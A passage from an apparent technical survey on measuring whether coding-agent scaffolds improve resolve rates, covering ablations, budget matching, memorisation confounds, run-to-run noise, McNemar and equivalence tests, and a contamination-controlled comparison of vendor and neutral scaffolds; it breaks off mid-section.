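Because of these interactions, a scaffold gain measured on one model applies to that model, and any wider claim needs more tests. On the larger set in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9.2 points and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 1.8. The effect of this switch varied across the four models by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The average effect across the four would be a loss of about 3 points, which is a poor estimate for either Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

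It is hard to predict which models will be sensitive to the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* found weaker models depend on it more. Zheng and colleagues likewise found the largest differences between scaffolds with their weakest model. A strong model can perhaps work around a clumsy tool or an unhelpful prompt. However, Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest range across scaffolds reported in *PolyWorkBench*. GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in every scaffold there but varied by 12.5 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, so sensitivity also depends on the tasks and the scaffolds.

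A team that uses only one model can compare scaffolds on that model alone, and should repeat the comparison when the model changes. A team that wants to claim a general improvement should test several models from different vendors, including one that was not trained on either scaffold if possible, and publish the gain for each. For example, the model developer Zhipu advertises that its scaffold ZCode beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with Zhipu's own model. Even if that figure is accurate, it is not evidence that ZCode would help someone who uses Claude or GPT.

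## Finding which part of a scaffold produces the gain

When one scaffold beats another on the same model, the result does not show which of its parts made the difference. A developer who wants to keep the useful parts and drop the expensive ones has to test each part separately, in an ablation.

### Setting up an ablation

A team can start from a minimal scaffold and add components, or start from the full scaffold and remove them. A minimal baseline is easier to interpret because fewer parts can interfere with each other, but it has to be a competent agent, since almost any addition will improve a broken one. Lewis checked the competence of a scaffold called Yuj before testing changes to it. With GPT-5.5, unmodified Yuj and mini-SWE-agent had the same outcome on 87.6% of the 500 Verified tasks.

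The model, tasks and limits stay the same throughout. If the team removes a tool, it also has to remove the instructions that mention it, or the model may keep calling a tool that no longer exists.

The team should also check that the component does its job and that the agent uses it. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) checked the first for an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks. With its memory removed, the agent kept repeating observations in 48 of 241 tasks, up from 14. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested a scaffold that automatically reminds a small Gemma 4 model of its last finding. The agent solved 47 of 98 coding tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. The model could also write its own notes, but did so in only 6 of the first 48 runs. A component can't show a gain when the agent doesn't use it, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about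 whether such notes help.

### Components that overlap or depend on each other

Removing parts one at a time can mislead when two of them do the same job. Suppose a scaffold has a search tool and a code index, and either is enough to find most files:

| | Without index | With index |
|---|---|---|
| Without search tool | 40% | 50% |
| With search tool | 50% | 51% |

Removing either part from the full scaffold lowers the score by 1 point, so a team might decide that both are useless, drop both and lose 11 points. Adding either part alone to the minimal scaffold raises the score by 10 points, so the team might overestimate what the two add together. The team has to run all four combinations to see that the scaffold needs one of the two.

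Other components may help only in combination. *Second Thought* (2026) adds several reasoning branches that run in parallel while the agent works. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro, the resolve rate was 48.7% without the branches and 52.0% with all of them. Adding only the branch that reminds the agent of earlier constraints lowered the score to 46.0%, but removing that branch from the full system caused the largest drop, to 48.0%. These differences are small, so chance may explain part of the contradiction.

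Establishing an interaction between components takes many runs. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components on question answering and mathematics, mostly with small models. In the first run on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, an agent with tools scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. Averaged over ten runs, the scores were 0.233 with tools alone, 0.215 with reasoning added, 0.193 with reflection added and 0.220 with both. The estimated interaction between reasoning and reflection therefore fell by almost two thirds, from 0.126 to 0.045.

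Liu also argues that adding one component at a time would stop at an accuracy of 0.22 on the mathematics benchmark and miss the best combination, which reaches 0.43. The paper's table contradicts this, because adding reflection to the agent with tools raises its accuracy to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since ten components have 1,024 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components with 8 of the 16 combinations. One design of that size runs the scaffold with no components, with each of the six pairs and with all four. This separates each component's average effect from the pairwise interactions, but it can't show which pair is interacting. A team that suspects a particular pair can test the four combinations of those two components.

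### SWE-agent's ablations in 2024

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for viewing, searching and editing code, then changed them one at a time. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with a limit of $4 per task:

| Version | Resolve rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without its syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
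| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Search that shows one result at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| Separate agent with only a shell | 11.0% | −7.0 |

The gain from the search commands depends on what they are compared with. The agent scored 2.3 points higher with them than with no search commands, and 6.0 points higher than with a search that shows one result at a time. With the one-at-a-time search, the model tended to step through every match and use up its budget.

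The losses from removing individual parts do not add up to the gain from the whole interface. Removing the edit command alone lowered performance slightly more than switching to the shell-only agent, which has none of the special commands. One likely reason is that the edit command and the file viewer work together, since the viewer shows the line numbers that the command needs.

Yang and colleagues also report that SWE-agent beat the shell-only agent by 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent was given a worked example. The shell-only agent scored 7.3% without one. When both agents had an example, SWE-agent led by 7.0 points.

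These results are now mainly of historical interest. Members of the same team later built mini-SWE-agent, which has no special commands and scores far higher with a modern model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the gap between scaffolds on the same model shrank from 19.4 to 3.8 to 0.9 points over three generations of models.

### Which components help which models

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran a more recent set of ablations with four models. They built a lightweight scaffold with a fixed loop and varied three components:

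- Context management: The scaffold either lets a run end when the context window overflows or uses one of four strategies to prevent this. It can replace old tool outputs with short stubs, do the same but let the model recall the originals, have the model write summaries, or combine all three methods. They tested each option with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.
- Planning: The model keeps a written plan, which the scaffold shows it at every turn.
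- Action space: The model has either eight tools for files, search, web pages and shell commands, or only bash.

They tested 176 settings on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows how many points each component added on Verified, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences:

| | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
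|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate with all components, 128k window | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| Combined context management, 32k window | +11.8* | +30.8* | +49.2* | +51.2* |
| Combined context management, 128k window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0* | +1.2 |
| Planning, 128k window | +11.6* | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Eight tools instead of bash only, 128k window | +15.0* | +1.6 | −3.6* | +23.2* |

Context management helped mainly by preventing overflow. Between the smallest and largest context windows, the share of Verified runs that overflowed without it fell from 78.7% to 8.7%, and the average benefit of the four strategies fell from 35.7 to 2.7 points. The option to recall old outputs had no measurable benefit, and models never used it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it.

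Planning raised the weakest model's score from 13.6% to 25.2%. It also reduced the share of that model's runs that ended before any edit from 68.6% to 27.8%. A simple reminder to keep working might have done as much, but Fan and colleagues did not test that. For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost by about 30%, mostly because they did less checking after their edits.

The effect of the tools is harder to interpret. In the bash-only version, the weakest model kept calling tools that had been removed, and on Terminal-Bench this ended 66% of its runs. Its 15-point gain on Verified therefore probably reflects habits from training as well as the usefulness of the tools. Removing the tools also removed automatic code checks. The tool set excluded web search because it could find published fixes, but included a tool for opening web pages. If the network was open, some of the gain could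 come from run-time leakage.

Model strength does not fully explain when the tools help. With them, Mistral scored 23.2 points higher on Verified but 6.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench, where it mostly used the shell even when it had the tools. Fan and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and they tested planning and tools only with the largest window and combined context management, so either component might matter more or less under tighter context limits.

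*Beyond the Model* (2026) added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold on ProgramBench, another coding benchmark. A set of tools raised the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and specialised sub-agents raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Context compression lowered both scores, possibly because it removed information the models still needed. Compression can therefore hurt an agent that has enough context left, even though it can help one that is running out.

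### A gain that disappears in a wide window

Lewis shows the same dependence on window size with a different scaffold. The control version of Yuj shows the model the full conversation and stops when the window is full. The treatment starts shortening older tool outputs once the prompt fills half the window, and leaves the newest four intact. It also tells the model to change approach when it repeats failing commands or keeps reading without editing, and it prevents a few common command errors. The main experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 Verified tasks, with 480 seconds per attempt:

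| Context window in tokens | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Solved only by treatment | Solved only by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

In the tight window, the treatment raised the resolve rate by 17 points. In the wide window, neither version ran out of room and the gain disappeared. The control solved 30 more tasks in the wide window than the treatment did in the tight one, so a user who can use a larger window would benefit more from that than from the treatment.

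The result in the tight window is fairly robust. The treatment also helped three other models, raising Devstral's total from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8's from 32 to 54 and Nemotron's from 16 to 25. On 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks that require a lot of reading, Qwen3.6's total rose from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window but fell from 101 to 99 in the wide one. Lewis chose the shortening settings partly from earlier runs on the same benchmarks, so the gains may include some tuning to those benchmarks. The rise in solved tasks remains significant on Pro, but not on Verified, when the analysis compares whole repositories instead of single tasks and corrects for multiple tests.

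A gain under tight limits may not carry over to looser ones, because the component fixes a failure that the tight limits cause. FeatureBench, a third coding benchmark, is a partial exception. Even in the wide window, the treatment raised the average share of target tests passed from 23.9% to 30.7%, although both versions fully solved only 5 of the 183 tasks. The treatment also combines several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much of any gain comes from context handling. Lewis proposes a follow-up that varies only the warnings about repeated work.

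### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Ablations test parts that a researcher has chosen, but a product's developers add and change many parts at once. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes together improved Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. They ran each of 35 successive releases twice on 50 Verified tasks, always with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

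The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%. Average token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, although the paper describes this as nearly double.

The study is good evidence against a large, steady improvement, but it could have missed a small one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the score differences between releases to real changes because the two runs of each release gave similar results. But 12.3% of task outcomes differed between the two runs. That variation alone would spread the 35 scores over about 10 points, and the actual range was 16. Every release also had the same limit of 600 seconds per task, which may have lowered the scores of later releases that took more steps.

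An increase in token use can go unnoticed when the resolve rate doesn't change. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the resolve rate stayed at 26%. Version 0.1.5 had rewritten search tools and a different way of passing tool outputs to the model. Ablating each change could show which one raised token use.

### Keeping the budget equal

A component can raise the score simply by making the agent do more work. If a new scaffold adds a reviewer agent and triples the cost, a fair comparison gives the old scaffold triple the budget too. The simplest way is to run the old scaffold three times and select a patch using the project's existing tests. If this matches the new score, the reviewer has no advantage over extra attempts. Similarly, a test of whether several agents work better than one should give the single agent as many model calls as the group.

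Settings with the same step limit can still differ in cost. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps in every setting, but planning raised the weakest model's cost from $0.02 to $0.09 per task, so four runs without planning would cost about as much as one run with it. Costs were fairly close in the main comparison in Yang and colleagues, averaging $1.67 per solved task for SWE-agent and $1.46 for the shell-only agent.

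In the tight window, Yuj's treatment used 80.7 million prompt tokens and the control used 37.8 million. A larger token budget would not have helped the control, because its runs were stopping at the window limit. Giving it a second, fresh attempt at each task would have been a fairer test, since this would have brought its total to about 76 million tokens. It is unclear how many more tasks the control would have solved.

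Some components are designed to use a larger budget, so it is better to test both versions at several budgets and plot resolve rate against cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends choosing a configuration based on both accuracy and cost. The plot can also show savings that don't appear in the resolve rate. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that restricting the tool set changed the cost while pass rates stayed tied.

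### How memory hides the value of a component

An ablation can make a search tool look less useful than it is, because the model may already remember which file to change and the team cannot remove that memory. The size of this effect depends on how often the model knows the file. Suppose a search tool raises the chance of finding the right file by 20 points when the model does not already know it. In Liang and colleagues' tests, models named a correct file from the issue alone for an average of 67% of Verified tasks and 50% of newer tasks from the same repositories. If the models already knew the file in those cases, the tool would help by 6.6 points on Verified and 10 points on the newer tasks. On private code that the model has never seen, it would help by the full 20 points. An ablation on new issues from famous projects can therefore still undervalue search.

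Memorisation can also make a component look more useful than it is. If a planning prompt helps the model recall test rules it has memorised, removing the prompt will lower the score more on exposed tasks than on clean ones.

To measure these effects, a team can run the same ablation on exposed and clean tasks and compare the results:

Effect of exposure = (with − without, exposed tasks) − (with − without, clean tasks)

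A negative result for a search tool would suggest that memorisation hides part of the tool's value. The two groups have to be comparable here too, because a component's effect can vary with the type of work, as it did in Mistral's results with the eight tools. The team also needs more tasks than for an ordinary ablation, because the result combines the uncertainty of two differences.

None of the component studies described above made this comparison. Lewis notes that the model's training exposure is the same for both versions of Yuj, but that the experiment does not measure whether this exposure changes the treatment's effect. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's age and SWE-agent's success, but they checked this only for the complete agent, not for each ablation. *ChainSWE* came closer by testing a memory component on bugs of different ages, but even the newest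 bugs predated the model's release, so they may have been in its training data.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the flat scores across the Qwen Code releases. If recall alone solved the same share of tasks in every release, that share could hardly exceed the lowest score, 23%. Under the recall formula, at least 77% of any real gain would still have appeared in the scores. The risk of memorisation hiding a gain is much greater for a model that already resolves over 90% of Verified.

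## Telling a gain from run-to-run noise

A scaffold can appear to help only because one run went well. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, three scaffolds running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored within 0.2 points of one another in their first run on the larger task set. In the second run, with nothing changed, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). A team that had made only the second run would have reported a scaffold gain, but over both runs the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

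### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies by chance. They tested twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each ten times on all 500 Verified tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The abstract gives standard deviations of more than 1.5 points, but only three of the twelve combinations clearly exceed that.

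Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way a server batches requests can still change the model's output. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file for the class it had to change, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second resolved the task.

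Lowering the temperature can also change the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using the temperature to reduce noise.

At the recommended temperatures, the two scaffolds had these average resolve rates, with standard deviations in brackets:

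| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) | +7.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) | +3.0 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) | −28.6 |

One run per scaffold is enough to see the 28.6-point gap, although the scaffolds' designs may not explain all of it, because nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls and R2E-Gym only 100. But for the 3-point gap, a team that compared just one of the ten runs from each scaffold could have measured anything from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 8.2.

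### Noise from the machines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, found that computing resources affect scores too. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01), and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks.

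Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. With three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the success rate by almost 4 points but cut errors by only 1.6 points. The agent could install large packages and run memory-intensive tests, which made the benchmark easier.

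The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic gives no confidence interval. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, the difference would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.8 points, so the rise is only about twice the standard error.

A strict memory limit could distort a scaffold gain if one scaffold needs more memory than the other, perhaps because it indexes the code or runs several agents at once. Rerunning both scaffolds under the same limit would not reveal this, so the team should check how often each one reaches the limit. The team should also alternate the two scaffolds on the same machines, so that both face the same server load. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. It recommends scepticism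 about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

### The rerun as a yardstick

A team can judge how much a new scaffold changes outcomes by comparing it with a rerun of the old one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* did this by counting the tasks whose outcome differed between two runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, reruns and scaffold switches each changed a median of 13% of outcomes, while model switches changed 26%. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reruns changed 6 to 8% of outcomes and scaffold switches changed 7 to 8%.

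An agent can solve different tasks from run to run even when its total score barely changes. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. Their figures imply that two runs typically had different outcomes on about 12% of the tasks.

A list of tasks that only the new scaffold resolved may therefore consist largely of lucky successes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* checked whether such wins recur, using the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, two scaffolds had different outcomes on the same task in both runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7. Twelve cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that each scaffold reliably resolves its own set of tasks.

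A scaffold can produce a gain even if it changes no more outcomes than a rerun does. In a rerun, the changes mostly cancel out, but if a new scaffold changed 13% of outcomes, all from failure to success, the score would rise by 13 points.

### Testing the gain on the same tasks

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. Suppose two scaffolds each run once on 500 tasks with the same model:

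| | Old scaffold resolves | Old scaffold fails |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold resolves | 330 | 30 |
| New scaffold fails | 20 | 120 |

The new scaffold resolves 360 tasks and the old one 350, a gain of 2 percentage points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 50 tasks that one scaffold resolves and the other doesn't, which split 30 to 20 in favour of the new scaffold. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.20. This p-value is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 50 differing tasks, the split would have to be at least 33 to 17, a gain of 3.2 points, to be significant.

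If *b* tasks favour the new scaffold, *c* favour the old one and *n* is the total number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Matching the outcomes task by task gives a standard error of 1.4 points here, and a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.8 points for the difference in scores. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of tasks would give a standard error of 2.9 points, about twice as large. Matching takes no extra runs, but it depends on having the result for every task, not just the two totals.

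Removing the tasks that have the same outcome under both scaffolds makes the gap between their scores look larger but no more certain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using the top thirty entries on the Verified leaderboard. When they kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty entries differed, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test still found no significant difference between the entries in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.

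### The smallest gain a test can detect

A team can estimate before a test how large a gain it is likely to detect. Let *d* be the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two scaffolds. For a small gain, the standard error is about √(d/n). The measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gain were exactly that large, the test would detect it only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured gain as often as it raises it. Detecting it four times in five requires a true gain that is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

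Smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

With *d* at 0.13 and 500 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is about 4.5 points. The formula assumes one run per scaffold and independent tasks. It is slightly optimistic: for 447 tasks and a *d* of 0.14, it gives 5.0 points, while *What Does a Harness Buy?* calculated 5.2 points for the exact test. The formula also fails for very small sets. A result cannot be significant if fewer than six tasks differ, so with a *d* of 0.14 and fewer than 55 tasks, no gain of any size would be detected as often as four times in five.

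Testing whether memorisation distorts the gain is harder, because the question is whether the gain on exposed tasks differs from the gain on clean ones. Both gains are uncertain, and their variances add up:

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d_exposed/n_exposed + d_clean/n_clean)

With 250 tasks in each group and a *d* of 0.13 in both, only a difference of about 9 points is detectable. That is twice the limit for a simple gain on all 500 tasks:

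| Total tasks | Smallest detectable gain | Smallest detectable difference between exposed and clean gains, with half the tasks in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.4 points | 12.8 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |

Adding exposed tasks can't make up for a shortage of clean ones. With 100 clean tasks, increasing the number of exposed tasks from 400 to 2,000 only lowers the limit from 11.3 points to 10.3.

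Testing each group separately and comparing the results is also a mistake. Suppose the gain is 5 points on 250 exposed tasks and 3 points on 250 clean ones, each with a standard error of 2.3 points. Only the exposed gain is significant, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the difference between the gains is 2 points with a standard error of 3.2, which chance could easily explain.

The best source for *d* is a pilot run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that the variance of the difference between two systems is often close to p(1 − p), where *p* is the resolve rate, and a team without a pilot run can use this as a rule of thumb. At a resolve rate of 70%, *d* would be about 0.21. This may be too high for two scaffolds with the same model, since their outcomes tend to be more alike.

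### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs reduce only part of the noise. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same task, from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. Adapting a formula from Miller, the limit with *K* runs per scaffold is:

Smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √((w + r/K)/n)

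Here *r* is the share of outcomes that a rerun changes, and *w* measures how much the scaffolds' true chances of success differ from task to task. With one run per scaffold, *w* + *r* equals *d*.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changes as many outcomes as a scaffold switch does. When this happens, *w* is close to zero and repeated runs help a great deal. With *r* at 0.13 and 500 tasks, five runs per scaffold then lower the limit for a simple gain from 4.5 to 2.0 points, and the limit for the difference between exposed and clean gains from 9.0 to 4.0. If *r* is 0.10 and *w* is 0.03, five runs lower the limit for a simple gain only to 2.8 points, and no number of runs brings it below 2.2.

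Wang's results suggest that *w* can be very small for similar systems. For two training runs that started from the same model, data noise on Verified was about a sixth of prediction noise. Averaging over five checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Two scaffolds might differ more from task to task than these closely related models did.

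Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Their calculation covers only prediction noise, which is the variation between runs on the same tasks. A team that does this many runs can learn whether one scaffold is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better on others. For example, if two systems each give the same answers on every run and score 50 and 52 on 100 questions, reruns would show no variation, but the 2-question lead would be little evidence of an advantage on new questions.

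An extra attempt at the same task also adds much less information than a new task, so five runs on 100 tasks are less informative than one run on 500. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task was at least 0.71 in every dataset. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* correctly accounts for this correlation by averaging each version's runs on each task, subtracting one average from the other, and calculating the standard error across tasks.

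### Tasks from the same repository

Verified takes all its tasks from twelve repositories, so the tasks are not fully independent. A search tool that suits Django's layout may help with many Django tasks at once, so those tasks provide less evidence than the same number from different projects. Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing results from the same source to be correlated. When Miller applied them to DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

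*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) estimates that 40 Verified tasks from two repositories measure a score only as precisely as 26 randomly chosen tasks. Much of this loss of precision comes from differences in difficulty between repositories. After adjusting for difficulty, the median correlation between tasks in the same repository was 0.012. Two scaffolds run on the same tasks face the same difficulty, so the loss may be smaller for a gain than for a single score.

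The choice of test matters when there are few repositories. Lewis reanalysed Yuj's 17-point gain in the tight window, comparing results within each repository. The treatment did better in six of the 11 repositories and equally well in the other five. A test that counts only the direction of each difference gives p = 0.03, or 0.0625 after correction for multiple tests. An interval that also uses the size of the differences runs from 9.6 to 20.1 points. This is much stronger evidence of a gain, but intervals based on so few repositories are unreliable.

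Large datasets can give precise results even with this correction. *Continue or Restart?* used a Qwen3.5 model to compare SWE-agent and OpenHands on 7,102 tasks. SWE-agent led by 14.1 points, and the 95% interval, computed by repository, was 12.3 to 16.0.

### Testing many scaffolds or components

At the 5% level, about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference will still look significant. A team that tests 20 useless components has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If the smallest of 20 p-values is 0.01, its corrected value is 0.20.

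Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove most of the significant differences. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, 194 of the 435 possible pairs among the top thirty Verified entries differed significantly before the correction, and 41 did afterwards. A team can lose fewer significant results by choosing one main comparison before it runs anything and treating the rest as exploratory.

The highest of many scores is also likely to be a lucky one, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this inflates the top score on Verified by 1.1 to 1.2 points.

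### Showing that a difference is small

A p-value of 0.20 does not show that two scaffolds perform equally well. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test cannot detect anything. To show that a difference is small, a team has to choose a margin in advance and run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

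In the example with 30 and 20 differing tasks, the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to +4.3 points, which is within a margin of 5 points but not 3. The interval includes both 0 and 4, so the test doesn't establish that the new scaffold is better or rule out a gain of 4 points.

A statistically significant difference can also be negligible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, on a set of safety benchmarks. ReAct's effect was significant (p = 0.017), but its 90% interval was within the study's 2-point margin for differences too small to matter.

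Choosing an equivalence margin after seeing the results makes it easier to get the desired answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* changed its margin from 10 points to 5 after running the larger task set. This change is less worrying because the narrower margin made equivalence harder to show.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. With a *d* of 0.13 and no true difference, one run per scaffold on 500 tasks has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least about 5 points. Getting the same chance with a 2-point margin would take about 2,800 tasks, or six runs per scaffold on 500 tasks if nearly all the noise is run-to-run.

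Claims that memorisation does not affect a scaffold gain need the same kind of test. If the measured gains on 250 exposed and 250 clean tasks are equal, with one run per scaffold, the 90% interval for their difference still extends 5.3 points in each direction. Memorisation could therefore be raising or lowering the gain on exposed tasks by 5 points.

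## A comparison with both controls, and how to judge a published claim

Few scaffold comparisons both hold the model fixed and use only tasks it could not have seen in training. The corrected September 2026 version of Mohsen Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* does both. Arjmandi tested whether a vendor's own scaffold solves more tasks than one that works with any vendor's models. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, and both models in the vendor-neutral scaffold deepagents.

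### How the study kept its tasks clean

Arjmandi collected 256 tasks. Of these, 179 come from four private codebases owned by Arjmandi's organisation and have hidden tests and gold patches, as in SWE-bench. The other 77 are programming-contest problems from LeetCode and AtCoder.

The contest problems are public, so a model could have trained on any that were published before its cutoff. Before any scored run, Arjmandi listed every model's training cutoff in a registry and froze the registry. The latest cutoff was 31 January 2026, for Opus 4.8. Every contest problem is newer than 2 March, which is 30 days after that cutoff. The 30-day buffer allows for a stated cutoff that is a little too early, but not for later fine-tuning on newer material.

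The registry is useful only if the vendor serves the model listed. The study also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the vendor had silently switched it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a March 2026 cutoff, the served model could have seen some of the contest problems in training. A program therefore compared the served model's identifier with the expected one before each batch of runs. This check catches a substitution under a different identifier, but not a change under the same one. The program also asked each model for its cutoff, but the answers were unreliable. DeepSeek V3.2 gave three different dates between July 2023 and July 2024.

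Each agent worked in its own virtual machine for up to 20 minutes. A separate program then extracted the patch and ran the hidden tests on it in a container. Arjmandi had first checked whether every gold patch passed, whether the unrepaired code failed and whether repeated grading gave the same result, and found one defective gold patch.

### From 256 tasks to 80

Running every combination on all 256 tasks would have cost too much, so Arjmandi selected 80. Both vendor scaffolds first attempted the full set once, Anthropic's with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Both passed 132 tasks, both failed 100, and they had different outcomes on the remaining 24. Arjmandi kept all 24 and used a fixed rule to add 28 tasks that both had passed and 28 that both had failed. The final set has 61 repository tasks and 19 contest problems, and each scaffold attempted every task twice:

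| Model | Vendor's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither vendor's scaffold has a clear advantage, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. Arjmandi called the result a "robust null" in an August version of the paper but has since dropped that description.

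The result also depends on what counts as a success. When time ran out, the program stopped the agent and graded whatever patch it had written. With Opus 4.8, deepagents ran out of time in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those patches passed. Anthropic's scaffold ran out of time only once. A June design document had a different rule, under which time-outs were failures. Under that rule, deepagents' successes with Opus fall from 80 to 69, and Anthropic's scaffold, with 78, leads by almost 6 points. With GPT-5.5, the lead of OpenAI's scaffold grows to about 3 points. A user who needs the agent to finish within 20 minutes would therefore draw a different conclusion from one who cares only about the patch.

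### Opposite signs on repository and contest tasks

With Opus 4.8, the small average difference combines two larger ones that point in opposite directions:

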